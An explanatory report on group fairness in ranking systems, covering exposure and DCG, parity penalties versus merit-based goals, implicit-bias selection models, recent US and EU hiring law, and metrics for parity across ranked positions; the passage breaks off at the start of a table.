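# Group fairness in ranking: parity penalties and their cost in ranking quality

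## How ranking systems place groups at different positions

Group fairness in ranking is a branch of machine learning research that studies how ranking systems distribute the higher positions among demographic groups. Search engines, product recommenders and tools that sort job applicants all rank people or items. Those near the top get most of the clicks, calls and interviews, so a group that usually ranks lower loses opportunities even when nobody rejects any of its members outright. One family of remedies trains the system to put the most relevant items first, as usual, but adds a penalty that grows as the groups' positions diverge. Researchers developed most of these parity penalties between 2016 and 2021, and have since argued about how much they reduce ranking quality.

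In a ranking, one candidate can rise only if another falls, unlike in a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. In their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) stress this dependence, which is why fairness methods built for classifiers cannot be applied to rankings unchanged.

### How a system learns to rank

Large ranking systems usually work in two stages. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues describe the search tool that recruiters use on LinkedIn, relying on the company's own publications, some of them several years old. A search engine first retrieves the profiles whose job titles, skills and work history match the query. A trained model then scores each retrieved candidate, and the recruiter sees the candidates in descending order of score. The score combines estimates of whether the person is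 qualified and whether they are likely to respond to the recruiter.

Learning to rank is the usual way to build the model in the later stage. The training data consist of queries, each with a set of items, and every item has a relevance label, a measure of how well it answers the query or how qualified the candidate is. Human assessors supply some labels, and companies derive many more from clicks, applications and hires. The system learns a scoring function that computes a score for each item from its features, such as a job applicant's years of experience and test results. For a new query, the system ranks the items by score.

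Training uses a loss, which measures how far the scores are from reproducing the labels. Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval*, sort losses by how many items they handle at once. A pointwise loss measures the error in each item's predicted relevance separately. A pairwise loss compares two items and grows when the model scores the less relevant one higher. A listwise loss compares the model's ordering of the whole list with the ordering implied by the labels.

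The order of a ranked list changes only when two items' scores cross, so a small change in a score usually leaves ranking quality the same, but a slightly larger one can make it jump. Standard training methods need a quantity that responds smoothly to small changes, so they minimise a smooth substitute for ranking quality. LambdaRank, a method from 2006, brings the substitute closer to the quality measure by weighting each pair of items by how much the measure would change if the two swapped places. The positions of groups also change in jumps, so training a model towards equal positions meets the same obstacle.

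Some ranking systems now use large language models. Some of those in the survey by Pandit and colleagues prompt a model with a query and a batch of passages and use its answer as the ranking, with no training on relevance labels. Others fine-tune a language model with a ranking loss, and only these have a training objective that could include a parity penalty.

### DCG, NDCG and exposure

The common yardstick of ranking quality is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen set out in 2002:

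DCG = Σ rel(i) × v(i), where v(i) = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

Here rel(i) is the relevance label of the item at position i, and v(i) is the position discount, the weight of that position. The discounts for the first six positions are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356, so a relevant item adds more to the total the higher it ranks. A common variant replaces rel with 2^rel − 1, which favours highly relevant items more strongly. Some papers use the natural logarithm, which multiplies every DCG in the formula above by the same constant.

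Raw DCG depends on how many relevant items a query happens to have, so researchers divide it by the DCG of the best possible order, the ideal DCG:

NDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is 1 when the items are ranked in order of their labels and lower otherwise. Researchers average it over queries and often count only the first k positions, which they write as NDCG@k.

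The position discount represents how much attention each position receives, and experiments support its general shape. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) randomly shuffled some of the recommendations in the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef to separate the effect of an item's position from its merit. The top slot drew 53% more clicks on Sowiport than it would have without position bias, and 87% more on JabRef (a click rate of 1.276% against an expected 0.683%). The exact curve, however, is a convention. Zehlike and colleagues note that attention may fall logarithmically or geometrically, and that researchers have not agreed on one definition of exposure.

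Exposure is the position discount an item receives. DCG multiplies the discount by relevance and so measures what the searcher gains; exposure leaves relevance out and measures what the ranked person or item gains. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, wrote it in a form that also covers systems that vary the order at random:

Exposure(d) = Σ P(d at position j) × v(j)

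A candidate who comes first in half of the rankings and fourth in the other half has an exposure of (1 + 0.431) / 2 = 0.716. A group's exposure is the average over its members, and the exposure gap is the difference between two groups' averages. For hiring, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* argues for counting exposure instead of selections because recruiters spend most of their attention on the top of the list, whoever they hire.

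### Six candidates for one job

Singh and Joachims give an example in which an employer searches for a software engineer and the system has six applicants, three men and three women. Relevance is a probability, so a score of 0.79 means that 79% of the employers who issue this query would find the applicant relevant. Sorting the applicants by relevance gives this list.

| Position | Candidate | Relevance | Discount | Relevance × discount |
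| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.820 |
| 2 | Man 2 | 0.81 | 0.631 | 0.511 |
| 3 | Man 3 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 4 | Woman 1 | 0.79 | 0.431 | 0.340 |
| 5 | Woman 2 | 0.78 | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| 6 | Woman 3 | 0.77 | 0.356 | 0.274 |

The men's average exposure is (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.710, and the women's is (0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356) / 3 = 0.391. The gap is 0.319, so the women receive 45% less exposure than the men, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower (0.78 against 0.81). The original paper reports a 30% shortfall, but the discount it states gives 45%. It also gives slightly different relevances in different places. The values above are the ones that reproduce its reported DCG of 3.8193, which uses the natural logarithm. With log₂ the DCG is 2.647.

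Ranking all three men above all three women puts the two groups as far apart as they can be in a list of six. Sorting discards the size of the score differences, so the gap in position would be the same whether each man scored 0.0001 or 0.5 higher than each woman.

NDCG does not reveal any of this. The order above has a perfect NDCG of 1 because it is the ideal order by definition. The labels are so close together that even reversing the list, with Woman 3 first and Man 1 last, only lowers NDCG to 0.985. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) makes the general point for hiring software that a ranker can have high average NDCG and still systematically demote one group.

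### Where the gaps come from

Part of the gap comes from the steep discount alone, because the order of a list matters less when people read more of it. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) tested this on 412 result lists from a résumé search engine, for job titles such as bartender and electrical engineer in US cities. Rankings were more likely to count as fair when users were assumed to view more results, and a ranking always counts as fair if the user views everything. Women were still under-represented more often than men at every level of attention the study assumed.

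LinkedIn's results follow a similar pattern. Behzad and colleagues collected rankings of around 26,000 candidates from 78 queries and inferred gender from first names. In almost all the queries where they could see nearly the whole candidate pool, women made up a smaller share of the top 25 than of the pool. The difference was close to zero beyond about rank 75. Some of that convergence is arithmetic, because the full list has the same proportions as the pool. The first few places will also be somewhat distorted in any ranking, since only one person can hold each position. But women were nearly always the underrepresented group near the top, where recruiters start.

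The labels may also be inaccurate, or may accurately measure the wrong thing. Platforms can't directly observe how deserving a candidate is, so they use proxies. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) examines relevance scores as one such proxy. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the men's entire advantage in the six-candidate example could come from bias among 3% of employers. Test scores raise a harder version of the problem. On the mathematics section of the 2015 SAT, a US college entrance test, the average score was 428 for Black, 457 for Latino, 534 for white and 598 for Asian test-takers. Observers often trace these differences to unequal conditions early in life. A ranker that learns from such scores will reproduce the differences.

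Accurate labels do not remove the risk either. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this with eight university applicants, six of whom are randomly assigned to the training set. The men in that set rank above the women, so the model may learn to give weight to sex and then rank a man above a better-qualified woman when it scores the other two applicants.

User feedback compounds these differences because items near the top get more clicks regardless of their relevance. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025) sets out to correct this bias. In a simple click model, which Singh and Joachims also use, the probability of a click is the probability that someone examines the position times the probability that the item is relevant. If the discount stands for the probability of examination, the last column of the table is each candidate's expected click rate, which averages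 0.577 for the men and 0.305 for the women. A platform that used raw click rates as its next relevance labels would turn a relevance gap of 0.03 between the groups into one of 0.27.

In recruitment, the data are even harder to interpret. A missing application can mean that the candidate never saw the job, was not interested, expected to fail or was unsuitable, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, and the log does not distinguish between these reasons. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the resulting loop: exposure shapes what users do, their behaviour becomes training data, and the retrained model determines the next round of exposure. Correction methods, such as the one in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), aim to recover relevance from clicks. They would bring the example back to a difference of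 0.03, so sorting would produce the same exposure gap as before.

Language models that score résumés can infer group membership even without names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested could infer gender and ethnicity from these details with high accuracy, and tended to favour variants that suggested Chinese and Caucasian men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models answered yes for male and female applicants. Ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured men. The studies used different résumés and outcomes, so they do not contradict each other, but anyone who plans to correct a ranker should first measure which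 group it disadvantages.

### Parity of ranks, and where to intervene

Parity of ranks is the condition that group membership does not affect the positions people or items get, whatever their relevance. Papers also call it demographic parity or statistical parity. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) adopts this assumption and flags any significant deviation from it as a sign of unfairness. One of several ways to measure parity is average exposure, which must be the same for both groups. The six positions in the example have a total exposure of 3.305, so the men and the women would each average 0.551. Because parity ignores relevance, the requirement would be the same if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Whether a ranking should aim for parity or follow merit is a separate decision.

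Engineers can address a gap between groups' positions at three points. They can change the training data, for example by correcting biased labels (pre-processing). They can change the training objective so that the model learns to give up some fit to the labels for more equal positions (in-processing). Or they can leave the model unchanged and re-order the finished list (post-processing), which LinkedIn reported doing in 2019.

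Parity penalties are an in-processing method. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) cites DELTR (2020) as an example. DELTR adds a term for the difference in exposure between two groups to an existing listwise loss. Zehlike and colleagues observe that re-ordering can guarantee a protected group its share of visibility, but may invite legal challenge because it intervenes at the moment of decision. A penalty acts only during training, so it guarantees nothing about the lists the trained model produces for new queries.

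## Deciding whether equal positions are the right goal

A penalty pushes a ranker towards the goal its designers chose, so they first need to decide between parity of ranks and merit-based fairness. Merit-based fairness means that a group's positions should match its relevance, or that equally relevant people should be treated alike regardless of group. Most of the disagreement is about how far to trust the relevance labels.

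### Goals that take relevance into account

Singh and Joachims wrote three possible goals as constraints on a ranking, each requiring some quantity to be equal for the two groups. The table applies them to the six applicants from the previous section, ranked by relevance.

| Goal | Quantity that must be equal | Men | Women | Average exposure the goal requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal exposure (parity) | average exposure | 0.710 | 0.391 | 0.551 each |
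| Exposure proportional to relevance | average exposure ÷ average relevance | 0.877 | 0.502 | men 0.561, women 0.540 |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | expected click rate ÷ average relevance | 0.712 | 0.392 | about 0.55 each |

Singh and Joachims call proportional exposure the "disparate treatment" constraint and proportional clicks the "disparate impact" constraint. Those terms mean something different in US employment law.

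The sorted list fails all three goals, since it gives the men 75% more exposure per unit of relevance. The goals also require nearly the same correction, because the applicants are nearly equal in relevance. They would require different corrections if the groups differed widely. Suppose every man had a relevance of 0.81 and every woman 0.02. Exposure proportional to relevance would then give the men about 40 times the women's exposure. No ordering of six people can do that, because even last place has a discount of 0.356. The most the men can get is 1.8 times the women's exposure, which they get when the list is sorted by relevance.

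When the members within each group are equally relevant, making clicks proportional to relevance would require equal exposure across groups, just as parity does. A click rate is exposure times relevance, so dividing it by relevance leaves only exposure. The constraint therefore takes much less account of merit than its wording suggests.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds come from research on classifiers. Equal opportunity holds when qualified people have the same chance of a positive decision in every group. Equalised odds also requires unqualified people to have the same chance in every group. In a ranking with yes-or-no labels, equal opportunity means that the relevant members of each group get the same average exposure, or the same chance of reaching the top k. It is then identical to Singh and Joachims's constraint on clicks. Equalised odds also requires equality between the groups'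 irrelevant members.

A ranker can meet equalised odds and still fail both parity and proportional exposure. Suppose two of the three men and one of the three women are relevant, and the ranker puts the three relevant people on top in random order and the rest below in random order. Every relevant applicant then has an expected exposure of 0.710 and every irrelevant one 0.391, regardless of sex. Parity fails because the men average 0.604 and the women 0.498. Proportional exposure fails in the other direction, because the men are twice as relevant on average but get only 1.2 times the exposure. "Merit-based" can therefore mean different goals, and a designer who rejects parity still has to say which one replaces it.

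### The argument over labels

The main argument for parity is that labels may reflect past discrimination. If employers underrated a group, its labels understate its true relevance, and a merit-based ranker reproduces the error while meeting its own definition of fairness. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of the SAT, where students who can afford test preparation get inflated scores, so two applicants with the same score may not have the same potential.

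Some advocates of parity accept that the labels are accurate but object to how the differences between groups arose, for instance through unequal schooling. Equal positions can bring better candidates to the top if the labels are wrong. But if the labels are accurate, equal positions give the employer a worse ranking now, and they have to be justified by their effect on the applicants' later prospects.

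The argument against parity is that relevance sometimes does differ between groups. Parity barely lowers ranking quality in the original six-candidate example, where Singh and Joachims report that DCG falls by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. If the women's relevances are lowered to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, parity still leads to the same solution, so about half the applicants the employer sees are unsuitable. DCG then falls by 21% (from 1.755 to 1.380, using log₂). The men who lose their places are also worse off, and the women gain attention from employers who will mostly turn them down.

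Singh and Joachims expect different applications to need different definitions of fairness. They note that few people would give strong rights to the books in a library search, but that job applicants are different.

### Which beliefs support which goal

Zehlike and colleagues organise this dispute with a scheme by Friedler and others, which separates the unobservable qualities that matter, such as intelligence and grit, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as test scores and grades. A decision, here a position in a ranking, depends only on the measurements.

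"What you see is what you get" is the belief that measurements reflect the underlying qualities with little distortion. Anyone who holds it has reason to prefer a merit-based goal, because treating equal scores equally then means treating people with equal qualities equally. "We are all equal" is the belief that group differences in the measurements come from the measurement process, for example from biased schools or tests, and it supports parity. The survey classifies eight methods for ranking by a given score in one table. Seven are based on this second belief, and the eighth is compatible with either.

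Nobody can check these beliefs from the data alone, because the distortion is in how the data reflect something unobserved. Outside evidence can still help. An employer could compare test scores with later job performance, although performance ratings may be biased too.

The survey also sorts methods by conceptions of equal opportunity in political philosophy. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that the best-qualified candidate win, with no credit for irrelevant advantages such as family status. A "formal-plus" version also requires that such advantages not skew the test itself, and the survey places equalised odds here. Substantive versions consider people's chances over a lifetime as well as in the present competition. One of them, luck egalitarianism, would rank each group separately and take the best from each list, which leads to something close to parity. Another, based on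 John Rawls's work, tries to estimate what people's qualifications would have been if equally talented people had equal prospects.

A parity penalty does not fit neatly into any of these frameworks, because the ranking loss it is added to still treats the labels as correct. Zehlike and colleagues observe that methods combining the two no longer clearly belong to one framework, and that some let the user move between frameworks by changing a parameter. The penalty weight λ is such a parameter. A small λ amounts to trusting the labels almost entirely, while a very large one amounts to ignoring what they imply about the groups.

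### When a representation rule raises true quality

If the labels are biased, parity need not reduce the true quality of a ranking. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this holds for the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 to make teams interview at least one minority candidate for each head-coaching job. Supporters say the rule counteracts bias. Critics reply that an all-majority shortlist may contain the strongest candidates despite the bias, and that interviewing weaker minority candidates could reinforce stereotypes.

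In the model, n majority and αn minority applicants compete for two places on a shortlist. Each applicant's true potential is drawn from the same power law, in which the chance of exceeding t is t^−(1+δ). A small δ means that a few applicants are far better than the rest. The committee judges the potential of majority applicants accurately but divides that of minority applicants by a bias factor β greater than 1.

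The case of unlimited bias, where the committee puts every majority applicant above every minority one, is the easiest to follow. Without the rule, the committee picks the two best majority applicants. With it, the best minority applicant replaces the second-best majority one. If the best of n draws has expected value z, the second-best has δ/(1+δ) × z and the best of αn draws has α^(1/(1+δ)) × z. The rule therefore raises the expected quality of the shortlist exactly when

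α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

With δ = 1 the threshold is 1/4. Suppose there are 100 majority applicants, whose best two have expected potentials of about 17.7 and 8.9, a total of 26.6. If 50 minority applicants also apply, the best of them has an expected potential of 12.5, and the rule raises the total to 30.3 by selecting that applicant instead of the second majority applicant. If only 16 apply, the best has an expected potential of 7.1, and the rule lowers the total to 24.8. With 25 minority applicants, the rule leaves the total unchanged.

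Ordinary bias makes the condition stricter, because a committee that can still recognise an outstanding minority applicant passes over fewer of them. For δ = 1 the exact condition, which holds for large n, simplifies to

2√α × (1+c)^(3/2) × [1 − √(c/(1+c)) × (1 + 1/(2(1+c)))] > 1, where c = α/β²

With equally large groups, this requires β above about 1.85, meaning the committee values minority applicants at no more than 54% of their true potential. With half as many minority applicants as majority applicants, the figure is about 35%. Under milder bias, the rule lowers the average quality of the shortlist. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if the rule helps for a shortlist of a given size, it helps for a longer one. When the distribution of potential has an upper limit, the rule helps under much milder bias. For equally large groups and a shortlist of two, almost any bias is enough, provided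 the pool is large.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to ranked lists. They measure quality by discounting merit by position, as DCG does, but use true rather than perceived merit. When both groups' merit comes from the same continuous distribution, the best possible ranking has, on average, a proportional share of each group in the top k, for every k. Their rule therefore requires at least that share of the disadvantaged group in every top k, and otherwise sorts by the biased scores. For merit spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and groups at least as large as the list, they prove that this recovers nearly all the lost quality as the list grows longer. The rule requires knowing only the group sizes, not the strength of the bias.

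Suppose three men have true merits of 9, 7 and 5, and three women have 8, 6 and 4, but the evaluator halves the women's scores to 4, 3 and 2. Sorting by perceived merit puts all the men first, because the lowest man's 5 is higher than the highest woman's 4. A rule that at least half of every top k, rounded down, must be women gives the order 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 in true merit. This is the ideal ranking, and its DCG, computed from true merit, is 1.7% higher than the sorted list's.

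Now suppose the evaluator was right and the women's merits were 4, 3 and 2. The same rule then gives merits in the order 9, 4, 7, 3, 5, 2, and DCG is 2.8% lower than under plain sorting. The evaluator's scores are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which case applies. The theorems assume that the groups have the same distribution of merit, which is "we are all equal" in mathematical form. Someone who rejects this belief has no reason to accept the theorems' conclusion.

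Equal average scores do not by themselves make equal positions the right goal. Celis and colleagues ran simulations on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, in which women made up a quarter of the candidates. In one simulation, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability and scaled up the women's scores until the two groups' means matched. Reserving between 11% and 19.4% of places for women raised the average quality of those admitted, but reserving a quarter lowered it, probably because the men's scores were more spread out, which left more men at the very top.

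The model also assumes that bias shrinks all minority scores by the same factor, which leaves the order within each group unchanged. Labels that are noisy or wrong about individuals would need another remedy. Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) covers people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) covers panels that select repeatedly and may revise their opinions as they see more minority candidates' performance.

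### Discrimination law in late 2026

The law limits a hiring platform's choice of goal. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. It also prohibits disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice screens out one group much more than another. An employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can answer by showing a less discriminatory alternative. The disparate impact test therefore starts near parity but allows gaps justified by merit.

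For decades the usual first check was the four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. A recruiter who interviews the top four of the six applicants selects all three men and one of the three women, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.33. Interviewing all six raises the ratio to 1. The rule covers who is selected but not the order in which a recruiter sees the applicants, so applying it to a ranking requires choosing a cut-off.

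Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under the opinion, liability would be limited to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and aptitude tests and similar procedures would be presumed job-related. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

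On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*). The commission approved the change as a final rule (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). The same day, it voted to stop collecting large employers' yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). However, disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, which the commission cannot repeal.

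Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He says it kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). A federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed in 2024 on the theory that a software vendor can act as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claims as a group. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. But under the agency theory, the company that trains a ranker may be liable for its gaps, as well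 as the employer who uses it.

Closing those gaps carries legal risk too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out two promotion exams for firefighters because nearly all the candidates in line for promotion were white. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Under the ruling, employers may still consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or otherwise alter the results, because of race or sex.

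Zehlike and colleagues cite *Ricci* when they warn that re-ordering a finished list may be open to challenge. By the same reasoning, a parity penalty looks safer because it shapes the scoring function before anyone has applied, much as an employer might redesign an exam. But this is only an analogy, since *Ricci* concerned written exams, and a penalty that uses each person's race or sex to shift group outcomes still uses those traits deliberately. If the trained model also takes group membership as an input, it gives different scores to otherwise identical applicants, which is hard to distinguish from adjusting scores. The Justice Department objected in 2026 that the guidelines pressed employers into race-based decisions, and the same objection would apply to many parity penalties.

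New York City requires employers to measure gaps between groups but does not limit the size of those gaps. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In the six-applicant list, the women's ratio would be 0, because all three men are above the median and all three women are below it. An employer could keep using a tool with a gap that large, though the published figure may help a plaintiff.

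EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it objectively. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Providers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not prescribe parity or any other ranking goal. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

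## Choosing a measure of parity across positions

Designers who choose parity need a measure of how far a ranking falls short of it. The training penalty includes this measure, and an auditor calculates it again on the finished system. *hyperFA\*IR* sorts most parity measures into exposure measures; prefix measures, which compare groups' shares of the top positions; and pairwise measures, which compare members of different groups two at a time.

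The measures agree when one group ranks entirely above the other, as in the six-applicant list sorted by relevance. They can disagree when the groups are mixed, so most of the examples below reorder the six applicants as man, woman, woman, woman, man, man.

### Shares of the top positions

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed three prefix measures modelled on NDCG. Each compares a protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list. The simplest is the normalised discounted difference:

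rND = (1/Z) × Σ |sᵢ − s| / log₂ i, for i = 10, 20, 30, …

sᵢ is the protected group's share of the top i positions, and s is its share of the whole list. Z is the largest sum that any order of the same people can produce, so rND is 0 when the shares match at every cut-off and 1 for the worst possible order. The discount falls slowly, so the top 10 has only twice the weight of the top 100.

The normalised discounted KL-divergence (rKL) replaces |sᵢ − s| with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

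sᵢ log(sᵢ/s) + (1 − sᵢ) log((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − s))

The normalised discounted ratio (rRD) uses |sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) − s/(1 − s)| instead, and sets a fraction to 0 whenever its numerator or denominator is 0. A top 10 made up entirely of protected members therefore gets the same value as a top 10 with none. Yang and Stoyanovich concluded that rRD makes sense only when the protected group is at most half of the list and does not have the advantage.

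The three measures were tested on artificial lists of 1,000 people, with 200, 500 or 800 in the protected group. A program filled each position in turn, choosing someone from the protected group with a fixed probability. All three measures were lowest when that probability equalled the group's share of the list. rND has a kink at zero, which makes it awkward to minimise with gradient methods. rKL is smoother and also works for more than two groups.

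Yang and Stoyanovich also ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants from the data that the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. They treated black defendants, 51% of the total, as the protected group. Ranking by predicted risk gave an rND of 0.44 but an rKL of 0.17. Ranking by prior arrests gave an rND of 0.23 and an rKL of 0.04.

Most of that difference comes from scale. If a list is half black and half white, a shortfall of 22 percentage points in the top positions is 44% of the largest possible shortfall, but its KL divergence is only 14% of the maximum. For a shortfall of 11.5 points, the figures are 23% and 4%, almost the same as for prior arrests. Both measures rate the risk ranking as less fair, but a threshold such as 0.2 would flag both rankings under rND and neither under rKL.

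Two prefix measures can also order the same rankings differently. When women, who made up 19% of the defendants, were the protected group, rND was slightly worse for the ranking by predicted violent reoffending (0.12) than for the ranking by prior arrests (0.11). rRD was better for predicted violent reoffending (0.14) than for prior arrests (0.16).

None of these numbers shows which group is nearer the top. That matters for COMPAS, where being near the top is bad because it means a high predicted risk. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) counts this lack of direction as a defect of all three prefix measures.

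The choice of cut-offs makes a large difference in short lists. The original formula cannot assess a list of six, which has no top 10. Raj and Ekstrand note in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) that the prefix measures treat any list with fewer than ten people of known group as perfectly fair. With every position as a cut-off and a discount of 1/log₂(1+i), the example order has an rND of 0.60. Strict alternation between men and women still scores 0.51, because one group must hold first place. With cut-offs at positions 2, 4 and 6, the example order scores 0.25 and alternation scores 0.

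In 2019 a team at LinkedIn proposed the normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ KLᵢ / log₂(1 + i), for i = 1, 2, 3, …, n

KLᵢ is the same divergence as in rKL, computed at every position, and Z is now the sum of the discounts. NDKL does not have a fixed maximum of 1, and no real list reaches 0. With logarithms to base 2, the example order scores 0.34, alternation 0.32 and the list with all the men on top 0.67. A short list therefore gets a fairly high NDKL in any order.

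### The exposure gap

This report defines the exposure gap as the protected group's average exposure minus the other group's. The gap is 0 at parity and always lies between −1 and 1. In the example order, the women average 0.521 and the men 0.581, so the gap is −0.060. The ratio of the two averages, here 0.90, can also measure parity, but it grows without limit when the other group gets almost no exposure.

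Unlike rND, the gap shows which group is behind. It also changes more when two people swap places near the top than near the bottom. Schumacher and colleagues point out that a training objective needs a measure whose best value is its minimum or maximum, but a signed gap is best in the middle of its range. A penalty therefore uses the square or absolute value of the gap, which discards the direction. Some training methods count exposure only in the top K positions.

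With three men and three women, no fixed order brings the exposure gap to zero. The group in first place has an average exposure of at least (1 + 0.387 + 0.356) / 3 = 0.581, reached only when its other two members come last. The order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man therefore has the smallest gap possible for a fixed order. The alternatives are to vary the order at random or to even out exposure over several lists.

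The result also depends on the discount. Raj and Ekstrand list four models of how attention falls with position. One assumes that a reader continues from each candidate to the next with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.5, the men in the example average 0.365 and the women 0.292. If it is 0.8, the men average 0.579 and the women 0.651. The averages are equal at about 0.62. Which group is behind can thus depend on how far down the list recruiters tend to read, so a designer should estimate the discount from records of actual reading where these exist.

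### Comparing people in pairs

Pairwise rank parity is the condition that a random member of one group is equally likely to stand above or below a random member of the other. Kuhlman (2020), in *Ranking for Decision Making*, includes a measure of this kind, called Rank Parity, among three pairwise measures of fairness. Schumacher and colleagues write pairwise statistical parity as:

PSP = (pairs the protected group wins − pairs it loses) / (all cross-group pairs)

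A group wins a pair when its member ranks higher. PSP is 0 at parity, 1 when the whole protected group is on top and −1 when it is at the bottom. In the example, each of the three women ranks above the last two men, so the women win 6 of the 9 pairs and PSP is 0.33.

PSP equals the men's mean rank minus the women's, multiplied by 2/n, where n is the length of the list. The women's mean rank is 3 and the men's is 4, so PSP = 1 × 2/6 = 0.33. Mean rank gives every position equal weight, so swapping first and second place changes PSP as much as swapping 99th and 100th. That suits a reader who goes through the whole list, but few recruiters read that far.

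### Selection into the top k

When an employer interviews a fixed number of people, the natural measure is the share of each group that reaches the top k. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, call their version ranking-based statistical parity (RSP):

RSP@k = standard deviation of (p₁, …, p_G) / mean of (p₁, …, p_G)

Here p_g is the share of group g's items that reach the top k, counted over all users, and G is the number of groups. RSP is 0 when p_g is the same for every group. Its maximum is √(G − 1), when a single group takes every place, so values for six groups are not comparable with values for two.

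With two groups, RSP is the difference between the selection rates divided by their sum. A selection ratio of four-fifths, the threshold in the old US guidelines, corresponds to an RSP of 0.111. Like rND, RSP does not show which group is ahead, so a designer has to look at the rates. RSP also ignores the order within the top k.

Zhu and colleagues tested Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a widely used recommendation method, on data about films, restaurants and products, using genres and categories in place of demographic groups. On the film data, RSP@5 across six genres was 0.41. A science-fiction film had a 0.65% chance of entering a user's top five, compared with 0.18% for a horror film. The recommender amplified a difference in popularity, since science-fiction films had received 2.5 times as many ratings per film as horror films but were 3.7 times as likely to be recommended.

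### Equal score distributions

A last option is to compare scores instead of positions, and call a ranker fair if both groups' scores have the same distribution. This is convenient because scores change smoothly during training, while positions jump. But Zhu and colleagues show that equal score distributions need not give equal positions. In their example, there are six items, three from each group, and each user sees the top two. Both groups' scores are spread evenly between 1.6 and 3.0, yet one group gets only two recommendations across all users.

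The smaller example below shows how this can happen. Each group has every score from 1 to 9 exactly once.

| User | Scores of group A | Scores of group B | Top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
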